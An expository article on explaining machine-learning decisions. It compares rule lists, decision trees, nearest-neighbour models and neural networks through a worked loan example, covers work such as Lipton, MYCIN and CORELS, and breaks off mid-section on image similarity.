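# Explaining neural networks, rule-based models and nearest-neighbour models, and whether network opacity can be remedied

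## Three kinds of model and what counts as an explanation

Explainable machine learning studies why models that learn from data give the answers they do, and how to convey this to people. The earliest AI systems were easy to interpret, as Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues recount in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019). Interpretation became harder with the success of deep neural networks, which learn their own way of solving a task.

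The reasons a person can get for a decision depend on the kind of model that made it. A bank that uses written rules can name the rule it applied to a customer, and a bank that compares each customer with earlier ones can point to those earlier customers. A bank that uses a neural network can show a long chain of arithmetic, mostly on numbers nobody has named, and researchers disagree about how far any procedure can turn that arithmetic into a reason.

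### Six loans and three models

A model here is a procedure that takes facts about a case, called input features, and returns an answer. Developers usually start with labelled examples, which are past cases whose right answers they already know. They use a training procedure to fit the model to these examples, hoping the model will also answer new cases well. Suppose a bank has records of six past loans, with income and debt in thousands.

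| Loan | Income | Debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | repaid |
| B | 60 | 20 | repaid |
| C | 45 | 5 | repaid |
| D | 30 | 20 | defaulted |
| E | 55 | 45 | defaulted |
| F | 25 | 10 | defaulted |

A new applicant, Q, has an income of 40 and a debt of 24. The bank wants to predict whether Q would repay.

A *rule-based model* makes predictions using explicit if-then conditions. It may be a list or set of rules, or a decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the inputs). One rule that fits all six loans predicts repayment if income is at least 35 and debt is at most 30, and default otherwise. Q meets both conditions, so the rule predicts repayment.

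A *nearest-neighbour model* (k-NN) stores the past cases and predicts the most common outcome among the k cases most similar to the new one. If similarity means straight-line distance on a chart of income against debt, and k is 3, then Q's neighbours are D, A and C. Two of the three repaid, so the model predicts repayment.

A *neural network* passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how much each quantity counts in each sum. The smallest networks compute the answer directly from the inputs. One such network for the loans gives income a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, and predicts repayment when the total is 25 or more. The repaid loans score 40 each and the defaulted ones 10, 10 and 15, so this network also gets all six right. Q scores 16, so the network predicts default.

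Networks in practical use have hidden layers between input and answer, made up of units called neurons, which each output a single number. The pattern of these numbers for a given input is the network's learned representation of that input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how early layers in an image model might respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without programmers writing them.

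The rule and the small network agree about every loan on record but disagree about Q. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that even models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one from features that hold up in new conditions and another from brittle shortcuts. If the bank refuses Q, the reason lies in the model it used and can't be found in the loan records.

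### Three senses of transparency

Researchers long called some models "interpretable" without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that the word covered several different ideas and distinguished three senses in which a model might be transparent.

Lipton called the strictest one *simulatability*. A model meets this standard if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the answer in a reasonable time. The two-condition rule meets it, and so does the two-weight network, which needs one subtraction and one comparison. People can disagree about what time is reasonable, but he thought there was little room for disagreement because people's ability to calculate is so limited.

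This led him to his best-known conclusion, that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models (which add up weighted inputs, as the small loan network does) are not intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. If a lender uses an ordered list of 10,000 rules and the first matching rule decides, a reader who wants to confirm that rule 9,000 settled Q's case has to check that the 8,999 before it did not apply. Checking the two-weight network's decision takes a few seconds. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) also argues that a person may be able to simulate a network with no hidden layers but not a very large number of simple rules.

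The argument compares a large model of one kind with a small model of another. It shows that a rule-based model is not necessarily readable, but not that a rule list and a network that do the same job equally well are equally readable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rated the common types of model and judged that trees, rule sets and k-NN gradually lose transparency as they grow, while networks with several layers are not transparent in any sense.

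*Decomposability*, Lipton's second sense, requires every input, parameter and calculation in the model to have an intuitive meaning. A question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, which a doctor would understand. If the bank first compressed its customer data into an anonymous "factor 1" and "factor 2", a rule about factor 1 would be as easy to apply as a rule about income, but Q would learn nothing from it. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model's weight for vaccination may suggest that it raises flu risk or lowers it, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. In his view, networks have some advantage here, because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made inputs to perform as well.

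The remaining sense, *algorithmic transparency*, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution. Lipton wrote that the procedures for training deep networks were demonstrably powerful, but that nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and most recently *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) kept the term but changed its meaning to the process that leads from input to answer. The change matters most for k-NN, which does almost nothing in training beyond storing the cases. k-NN easily qualifies in this newer sense, since anyone can follow the instruction to find the most similar cases and take their majority answer.

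Researchers disagree about how interpretable k-NN is. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, report that a 2007 review by the computer scientist Sotiris Kotsiantis rated k-NN and neural networks as very poor in interpretability, and trees and rules as naturally easy to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count k-NN as transparent and compare it to the way people decide from experience of similar cases. Both views have some merit, because the bank can show Q the files of D, A and C, but the model contains no general statement about who repays.

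### One answer or the whole model

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to understand a single answer or the model's behaviour in general, and a good explanation of one can be useless for the other. Under the bank's rule, borrower E fails because a debt of 45 exceeds 30. Computer scientists call this a sufficient reason, because it settles the result whatever E's income is. For some kinds of model, sufficient reasons are very hard to compute. This one explains E's result completely, but someone who heard only this would not learn that the bank has an income threshold.

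A decision tree that puts each applicant through 20 yes-or-no questions can contain more than a million questions in all (2²⁰ − 1, if every branch is full). The 20 questions explain one decision reasonably well, but nobody could survey the million. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might come in two varieties, one that depends on the total size of the model and one that depends on the work needed for a single answer. Networks pose a further problem, because researchers often explain a single answer by approximating the network's behaviour near that input. Belle and Papantonis caution that such local explanations do not necessarily hold for the model as a whole.

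### Explanations by design and after the fact

A model is *interpretable by design* if its developers built it so that its own computation can serve as its explanation. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. It might be a sentence written by a second program, a simpler model that imitates the original, or a display of similar past cases. Lipton saw a practical advantage in post-hoc explanation, which lets developers explain an opaque model without giving up any of its accuracy. He also noted that people explain themselves in much the same way. Human brains have none of his three forms of transparency, and people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another.

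Lipton also took the comparison with humans as a warning. University admissions officers have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality", but journalists and social scientists he cites say these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users are satisfied may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that also hide the real basis for a decision.

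*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Suppose the bank's rule accepts Q, and a clerk writes that Q's income comfortably exceeds Q's debt. The statement is true and sounds like a reason a lender would give, but it is unfaithful because the rule never subtracts debt from income. The small network does subtract debt from income, and it would have rejected Q.

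Jacovi and Goldberg think that when a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will take it for the model's actual reasoning. People's ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, because if they already understood the model they would not need an explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

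Models that are interpretable by design have to meet the same standard. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues for using them instead of trying to explain black boxes, but Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking. They point to attention, a component of many language networks that gives each word of the input a weight. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, until tests in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

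Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and between regions of the input. Their premise fits summaries of large networks better than it fits the bank's two-condition rule, which is its own explanation and loses nothing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that any test of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation, since a test that every explanation would pass is no evidence for any of them.

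### Opacity when nothing is secret

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, which is often all people mean when they call a model a black box. Companies and governments withhold some algorithms to protect trade secrets or to stop people gaming them, and disclosure to the public or to an auditor would end this opacity. The second is a lack of technical knowledge. Some algorithms are open to view but unreadable to anyone without training in programming, which education or expert help can remedy. The third, Burrell's main concern, remains even for a trained expert with full access. It arises because learning algorithms, at the scale at which they are useful, optimise over a great many variables at once, and the result need not match any human style of reasoning. One of her examples is a network that identifies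 handwritten digits without breaking the task into steps a person would recognise, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval.

European law now treats secrecy and intelligibility as separate problems. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a judgment from that February about an Austrian mobile phone operator, which refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. The Court also held that handing over the algorithm would not satisfy the customer's right to an explanation, because "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not concise and intelligible enough. It suggested telling the customer how far different personal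 data would have changed the result. A *counterfactual explanation* states the smallest change in the data that would have altered the result. For example, Q would have succeeded under the small loan network with a debt of 15 instead of 24.

Some developers of large networks disclose nearly everything they can. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full account of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. *Instella* (2025) presents a family of language models with three billion parameters, whose developers released not only the weights but also the training data recipes, preprocessing scripts and training settings. An outsider with the right hardware can reproduce every multiplication behind an answer.

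That outsider still lacks a reason. In the loan network, the weight of −1 has a meaning because it multiplies debt. A weight deep inside a large network multiplies the output of some neuron, and nobody chose what that neuron should respond to. The neuron's behaviour developed during training because it reduced errors. To say what the weight contributes, a researcher must find out which inputs make the neuron respond, which depends on all the earlier layers, and how its output affects all the later ones. The network's size makes this work longer, but size is only part of the difficulty. A list of a million lending rules would take months to read, yet each rule would still be a statement about income and debt.

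Barez and colleagues write that people specify how networks learn but not what they learn. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an April 2025 essay that outsiders are often alarmed to hear that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that they are right to be concerned. Anthropic lacks this understanding even though it has every weight of its own models. Barez and colleagues point out that full access still lets researchers observe any internal state of an artificial network, change it, and see what happens to the answer, which neuroscientists mostly cannot do with a brain.

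## How rules and decision trees give reasons

A decision tree or a rule list works directly on the inputs, unlike the deeper layers of a network, so if the inputs have names, a person can put every step into words.

### Growing a tree from the loan records

A tree-growing program starts with all the past cases in one group and looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. The Gini index is a common measure of a group's impurity, meaning how mixed its outcomes are. If a share p of the borrowers in a group repaid, the index is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when all the outcomes are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split, as they are for the six loans.

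The program tries every threshold halfway between neighbouring values of income, then does the same for debt. A split at an income of 37.5 puts D and F, who both defaulted, in a group with an impurity of 0. The other group holds A, B, C and E. Three of these four repaid, so its impurity is 1 − (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 0.375. The average impurity, weighted by group size, is (2/6 × 0) + (4/6 × 0.375) = 0.25. No other first split gives an average this low, and the best split on debt gives 0.4. Within the group of four, a second split at a debt of 32.5 separates E from the three who repaid. The program then stops because every group is pure.

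Q has an income of 40 and a debt of 24, so the tree predicts repayment. The reason is the path Q took through the tree, "income above 37.5 and debt at most 32.5". This reason is faithful because the tree predicts repayment for anyone who meets both conditions. The exact numbers are less well justified. Any income threshold between 30 and 45 would separate the same loans, and the program took the midpoint.

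### Rule lists, rule sets and conflicts

The same model can be written as a *rule list*: if income is at most 37.5, predict default; otherwise, if debt is above 32.5, predict default; otherwise, predict repayment. As in the lender's list of 10,000 rules, the first rule that applies decides the case, and the last rule covers everyone else.

A *rule set* has no order, so its rules can contradict each other. Suppose the bank has one rule that predicts repayment for incomes of at least 35 and another that predicts default for debts above 30. Borrower E, with an income of 55 and a debt of 45, meets both. The bank could rank the rules, but the ranking would then be part of the reason for E's result. It could also allow only rules that predict default, and predict repayment when none of them applies. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines rule sets this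 way, which prevents conflict because all the rules give the same answer. However, the only reason an accepted applicant gets is that no rule predicting default applied. A third option is to give each rule a weight and add up the evidence from the rules that apply.

### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, took this third approach. It advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe, using rules its developers had obtained from medical experts. Most rules had a certainty factor. Under one rule, if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there was "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it was *Neisseria*. When rules supported competing conclusions, the program compared their accumulated certainties.

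MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the facts it needed, and asked the doctor for those it could not infer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how it kept a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each had succeeded. This record made explanation fairly simple. When a doctor typed WHY in reply to a question, the program moved one step up the record and printed the rule that needed the fact. When the doctor typed HOW, it moved down the record to the source of a fact already established.

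In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts it has already established and prints the rule that would combine them with the missing one. When the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the next goal, which is to determine the organism's identity, and the rule that leads from category to identity. The doctor then asks HOW the program concluded that the organism can live with or without oxygen. It cites a rule that gave this conclusion a certainty of .8, against .2 for an organism that lives only without oxygen. When the doctor asks how it got the result of the staining test, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

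These answers are faithful because they display the rules the program used, but they were much less helpful to students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of Clancey's 1983 article, describes his attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule read, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not explain why it was right. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that he had known what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

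MYCIN also could not give a reason for the order of its questions. Sometimes a rule's author had ordered its conditions deliberately, but the program had no record of why. In other cases the order had no purpose. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids merely because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

Clancey showed that people can supply some of what is missing. He wrote a program that restated the 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. This required medical knowledge from outside the rules, and physicians he asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not.

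A rule that a program learns from data comes with even less justification. There may be a good economic reason why borrowers with incomes above 37.5 tend to repay, but the tree-growing program chose that threshold only because it separated six loans.

### Searching for the best rule list

If a learned rule is supported only by its fit to the records, it matters whether another rule of the same kind would fit better. The procedure that grew the loan tree cannot determine this because it is *greedy*, meaning that it picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. Suppose borrowers repay when they have both a job and a mortgage or have neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting the borrowers by job alone leaves the groups as mixed as before, and so does splitting them by mortgage alone. A greedy program therefore rates both questions as useless, although the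 two answers together determine who repays.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that finds a rule list and proves that no other list made from the same conditions has a better score. The score to minimise is

R = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λK,

where K is the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct more than 0.5% of the training cases to be worth adding.

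Checking every list is impossible in practice, since 122 candidate conditions yield about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four. CORELS avoids most of this work with a method called branch and bound. It builds lists one rule at a time from the top. Later rules don't apply to cases that earlier rules have already classified, so they can't correct earlier errors, and the penalty can only grow. The errors so far plus the penalty so far are therefore a lower limit on the score of every list that begins with the same rules. Suppose the best complete list found so far scores 0.340, and two opening rules already misclassify 33.5% of the cases. With a penalty of 0.010, every list that starts with them will score at least 0.345, so the program discards them all at once. It also discards rules that apply to too few cases, and keeps only the best ordering of any given set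 of conditions. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably optimal.

Angelino and colleagues tried CORELS on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. They compared it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose workings are secret. They trained and tested CORELS ten times on different divisions of the data, and seven of the ten runs produced this list or a close equivalent:

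1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–22 and has 2–3 prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The lists were right about 66.5% of people in the test data on average, and COMPAS about 66.0% when medium and high scores counted as predictions of re-arrest. Results varied by about two percentage points between test sets, much more than this gap, so the two did equally well. COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, while the list uses only age, sex and number of prior offences.

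Anyone can see from the list that a 20-year-old man with no record counts as a risk and a 20-year-old woman with no record does not. People can argue about whether that is acceptable, which is much harder with a secret score. Although the list contains no condition about race, it wrongly predicted re-arrest more often for black people than for white people, the same disparity that had made COMPAS controversial. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history, which differed between the groups in these records, could explain the pattern in both models. They also caution that their lists should not guide policy, because the lists make predictions without describing causes. Clancey's complaint about the tetracycline rule applies here too, because the list doesn't explain why 21-year-olds with two prior offences are likely to be re-arrested.

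CORELS works with yes-or-no conditions. Quantities such as income are harder to handle because there may be as many possible thresholds as there are records. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) calls an exhaustive search over these thresholds prohibitive and uses bounds to narrow the search. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) points out that a user who stops a long exact search early may get an unfinished tree that is worse than a greedy one.

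Finding a fully optimal tree may not be worth the extra computing time. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) found that a program can optimise the upper part of a tree and choose the questions near the bottom greedily. This made their algorithms orders of magnitude faster than exact ones, with a negligible loss in performance.

### Conditions that do no work

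Reading out the path does not always give a good reason, even for the six loans. Borrower E had an income of 55 and a debt of 45, so E's path is "income above 37.5 and debt above 32.5". A bank that read this out would be telling E that a high income was part of the reason for refusal. The income condition is unnecessary, because the tree predicts default for anyone with a debt above 32.5.

The bank could ask about debt first and income second. The new tree would give every applicant the same answer as the old one, and E's path would shrink to "debt above 32.5". But F, who had low income and low debt, would have the path "debt at most 32.5 and income at most 37.5", and F's low debt would look like a reason for refusal.

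No arrangement of the questions avoids this. The tree predicts default if income is low *or* debt is high, and *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proved that "or" always causes the problem. If a model has 50 yes-or-no inputs and predicts yes when at least one of them is yes, a tree must test the inputs one at a time and can stop at the first yes. When only the last input tested is yes, the path lists 50 conditions, although the last one is enough by itself.

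Unnecessary conditions are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on dozens of public datasets with two different programs and found them in 32.1% of the paths from one program and 46.9% from the other. In published examples of trees optimised to be small and accurate, the figure was between 55% and 75%. Izza and colleagues worry that in medicine the extra conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

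Their remedy is to test each condition on the path in turn. For E, the first test drops the income condition and checks whether anyone with a debt above 32.5 could now reach a prediction of repayment. Nobody could, so the income condition is removed. The second test drops the debt condition. An applicant with an income above 37.5 and a small debt would then reach repayment, so the debt condition is kept. It is a sufficient reason on its own, and nothing more can be removed. Removing the redundant conditions from a whole tree took a fraction of a second on average.

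A decision can have more than one trimmed reason. In one tree, a path of ten conditions contained 39 irreducible reasons, each using two to four inputs, and whoever explains the decision has to choose among them. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, five or six inputs were enough to explain a path of 40 conditions. Trimming helps less with very large trees. In a tree of 9,969 nodes (questions and answers together), some paths still needed 10 or more inputs after trimming, and the tree was right only 76% of the time.

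### Reasons that change with the data

A small change in the records can change both the prediction and the reason for it. If the bank loses the file on borrower C, the incomes on either side of the first split are 30 and 50 instead of 30 and 45, and the threshold moves from 37.5 to 40. Q's income of 40 is not above the new threshold, so the new tree predicts default. Both trees classify all six original loans correctly.

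The penalty on length makes the rule lists somewhat more stable. With λ at 0.005, CORELS produced nearly the same re-arrest rules in all ten runs, but Angelino and colleagues found more variation when they lowered the penalty and let the lists grow longer.

Even with fixed data, many trees may perform almost equally well. Researchers call these near-best models a *Rashomon set*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports a set of 6,573 trees for one artificial dataset, which between them made 1,373 different sets of predictions. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) notes that many close alternatives can exist even when there is a single best model. A proof that a model is optimal, such as the one CORELS supplies,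 therefore does not show that its reasons are much better supported than those of the next-best models.

Some of this variety is superficial. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) examined near-best trees for four datasets, including the COMPAS data, and found that many had the same logic in a different shape, like the two loan trees that test income and debt in opposite orders but always give the same answer. When trees give different answers, having a choice can be useful. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present a much faster way to find almost all of a Rashomon set, and suggest that users could pick a tree from it that fits their knowledge of the subject. A loan officer might reject a tree with an implausible threshold and lose almost no accuracy. An applicant refused by the chosen tree could still object that another tree,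 nearly as good, would have approved the loan.

### Inputs without meaning

All of these reasons depend on the inputs for their meaning. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that a model's inputs may be the pixels of an image as easily as a person's age or weight. A small decision tree could recognise handwritten digits from pixels, and its reason for classifying an image as a 7 might be that pixel 212 is dark and pixel 480 is light.

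Anyone could check that reason against the image, but it does not refer to a stroke, a corner or any other part of a 7. If the writer had placed the same digit slightly to the left, the same two questions would test different parts of it, and the answer might change. A tree could give a better reason if its inputs were facts such as "has a closed loop". Another program would first have to compute those facts from the pixels, and the tree's path would not explain how it did so.

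## How nearest-neighbour models give reasons

The reason a nearest-neighbour model can supply is the list of past cases that decided the vote, since it has no thresholds to read out. These cases can help even when the inputs are hard to put into words, because someone who learns nothing from "pixel 212 is dark" can still see whether two handwritten digits are alike. But much of the explanation lies in the formula that decides which cases count as similar.

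### Finding the neighbours

The usual formula is straight-line distance. For a new case x and a stored case u, each with m inputs, it is

d(x, u) = √((x₁ − u₁)² + … + (xₘ − uₘ)²)

The distance between Q (income 40, debt 24) and D (income 30, debt 20) is √(10² + 4²) = √116, or about 10.8. The model calculates the distance from Q to every stored loan, then takes a vote among the k nearest. The last two columns of the table show how the order changes under two other distance measures.

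| Loan | Outcome | Distance from Q | Distance with debt divided by 10 | Angle from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 17.2 | 10.1 | 19.7° |
| B | repaid | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.5° |
| C | repaid | 19.6 | 5.3 | 24.6° |
| D | defaulted | 10.8 | 10.0 | 2.7° |
| E | defaulted | 25.8 | 15.1 | 8.3° |
| F | defaulted | 20.5 | 15.1 | 9.2° |

With k = 3, D, A and C vote two to one for repayment, as before. With k = 1, only D counts and the prediction is default. With k = 6, all the loans vote and the result is a tie for every applicant. According to *Accurate, Efficient, and Explainable Deep Learning Approaches for Environmental Science Problems* (2026), a small k makes the model sensitive to noise, while a large k can smooth away real differences. Developers often try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out cases, which is a reason to use that value in general but not a reason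 specific to Q.

The prediction also depends on the units. Suppose the bank starts recording debt in tens of thousands but leaves income in thousands. Differences in debt shrink to a tenth and add almost nothing to the sum. C, whose income is closest to Q's, becomes the nearest case, and the prediction for k = 1 changes from default to repayment, although the borrowers are the same.

Developers usually prevent this by rescaling every input to have the same spread. Rescaling would hardly affect the six loans, whose incomes and debts already vary by similar amounts. Rescaling makes the choice of units irrelevant, but it also gives a typical difference in income the same weight as a typical difference in debt, which may be wrong.

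The last column of the table uses another common measure, the angle between two cases when each is drawn as an arrow from zero. With two inputs, the angle depends only on each case's ratio of debt to income. By this measure, D, E and F are closest to Q, and all three defaulted, so the vote against Q is unanimous. A lender who cares about debt relative to income might prefer this measure.

The bank could also give closer neighbours more weight. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020), a tutorial, describes dividing each vote by the neighbour's distance, d, or multiplying it by e⁻ᵈ. If the votes are divided by distance, A and C together still narrowly outvote D. If they are multiplied by e⁻ᵈ, D's vote is about 600 times as large as A's, so the same three neighbours predict default.

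### What the list of neighbours leaves out

Suppose the bank chooses straight-line distance and k = 3, and shows Q the files of D, A and C as its reason. This explanation is faithful, because the model did count their votes. But it doesn't show which similarities mattered. D is close to Q mainly because their debts are similar, and C mainly because of similar income.

The list also omits F, although the result depended on F. In a vote of three, repayment wins if the second-nearest repaid loan (here C, at 19.6) is closer than the second-nearest defaulted loan (F, at 20.5). If Q had earned 39 instead of 40, F would have been closer than C and taken its place, and the prediction would have been default.

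Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, use comparisons like this to work out how much each input contributed. If one subtracts the squared distance to C from the squared distance to F, the squares cancel and leave a simple weighted sum:

40 × (income − 35) − 10 × (debt − 7.5)

The numbers 35 and 7.5 are the income and debt halfway between C and F. A positive total means that C is closer. For Q, income contributes +200 and debt −165, for a total of +35. Q's income therefore counted towards repayment and slightly outweighed Q's debt, which counted against it.

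Bley and colleagues proved that a three-layer neural network built from such comparisons makes exactly the same predictions as k-NN. Each unit in the first layer has a clear meaning because it compares two identifiable past cases with opposite outcomes. The other two layers select the comparison that decides the vote. To explain a prediction, their method averages over several pairs near the decisive one.

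They tested the explanations by replacing inputs one at a time, starting with those rated most important, and measuring how soon the prediction changed. Their method did better than two general-purpose alternatives on 9 of 11 datasets.

Other ways of scoring the inputs can give different answers. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) score each input by comparing the new case's average distance on that input from the nearest cases of each outcome. With the two nearest loans of each outcome, the repaid loans A and C differ from Q by 16.5 in debt on average, and the defaulted loans D and F by 9, so debt counts against repayment. With all three loans of each outcome, the averages are 12.3 and 13, so debt counts slightly in favour. In tests on five datasets, the k-NN scores were on average less stable under small changes to the inputs than scores for neural networks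 or random forests (groups of decision trees that vote).

### Neighbours and precedents

Citing past cases resembles legal reasoning, but a court's precedent includes the judge's reasons as well as the facts and outcome, and those reasons guide later judges who use the case (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). The bank's file on borrower A records A's income, debt and repayment, but not why A repaid.

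Lawyers can also argue that a similar case does not apply. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), which proposes using precedents to guide decisions by people and AI systems, argues that showing a decision-maker similar cases is probably not enough. A precedent supports the same decision in a new case if the circumstances are substantially similar, unless they differ in a critical way that defeats the original argument. A loan officer might dismiss C as a precedent for Q because C owed only 5. The model, however, gives C a full vote whenever it is among the three nearest.

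*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly holds that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome was reached over another, and describes representing precedents by the facts that led to their outcomes. Precedents also differ in authority. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) models courts that can overrule earlier decisions, and decisions that lose their force because they overlooked relevant law. Ordinary k-NN gives every neighbour an equal vote, and a loan that a clerk wrongly marked as a default still counts as a default until someone corrects the record.

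The list of neighbours makes such errors easier to find. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends examining the neighbours behind wrong predictions for ways to improve the distance formula, and describes this kind of evidence as vital in healthcare. If a hospital's model kept matching children with adults, a doctor who saw the matched patients would notice, and the developers could give age more weight.

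### When every case is about equally far away

With enough data, even a single nearest neighbour predicts fairly well. Cover and Hart proved this in 1967. Let R\* be the lowest error rate that any method could achieve from the same inputs. It is above zero if people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. As the number of stored cases grows without limit, the error rate R of the nearest-neighbour model with k = 1 satisfies

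R\* ≤ R ≤ 2R\*(1 − R\*)

The reason is that, with enough cases, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new case. Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain income and debt repay. The best possible method always predicts repayment for them and is wrong 10% of the time. The nearest-neighbour model predicts that a new applicant will do what one similar applicant did, so it is wrong when one of them repays and the other defaults, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Cover and Hart's proof put conditions on how the data are distributed, and Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gave two further proofs.

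Near-identical neighbours become very rare when there are many inputs. Suppose a bank stores yes-or-no facts about its customers, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. The distance between two customers is then the square root of the number of facts on which they differ. With 4 facts, distances range from 0 to 2, and Q will probably have exact matches. With 100 facts, about 95% of customers differ from Q on 40 to 60 of them, so their distances from Q are between 6.3 and 7.7. With 10,000 facts, about 95% of customers are at distances between 70.0 and 71.4. The differences on individual facts average out, so everyone is about equally far from Q.

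In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved that the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1 whenever the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average as inputs are added. In a simulation with a million random points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest with one input, but only four times as far with 20. Results were nearly the same when the inputs were correlated.

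Another test used about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers summarising its colours. In 15% of the searches, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one. A model can still correctly identify the nearest case in such a search, but many other cases may be nearly as close, and a small measurement error could change which one it identifies.

Many inputs do not always cause this problem. Beyer and colleagues found that distances stayed informative when all the points lay on a plane, however many inputs described them, because only two quantities varied independently. Neighbours also remain meaningful when the data form tight clusters and the new case falls inside one.

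### Borrowing a network's sense of similarity

Images pose a further problem, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between them often fails to match how similar they look to people. If a black-and-white image shows a vertical line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels. A blank image differs from the original by only 20 pixels, so by straight-line distance the blank image is closer to the original than the image with the shifted line is.

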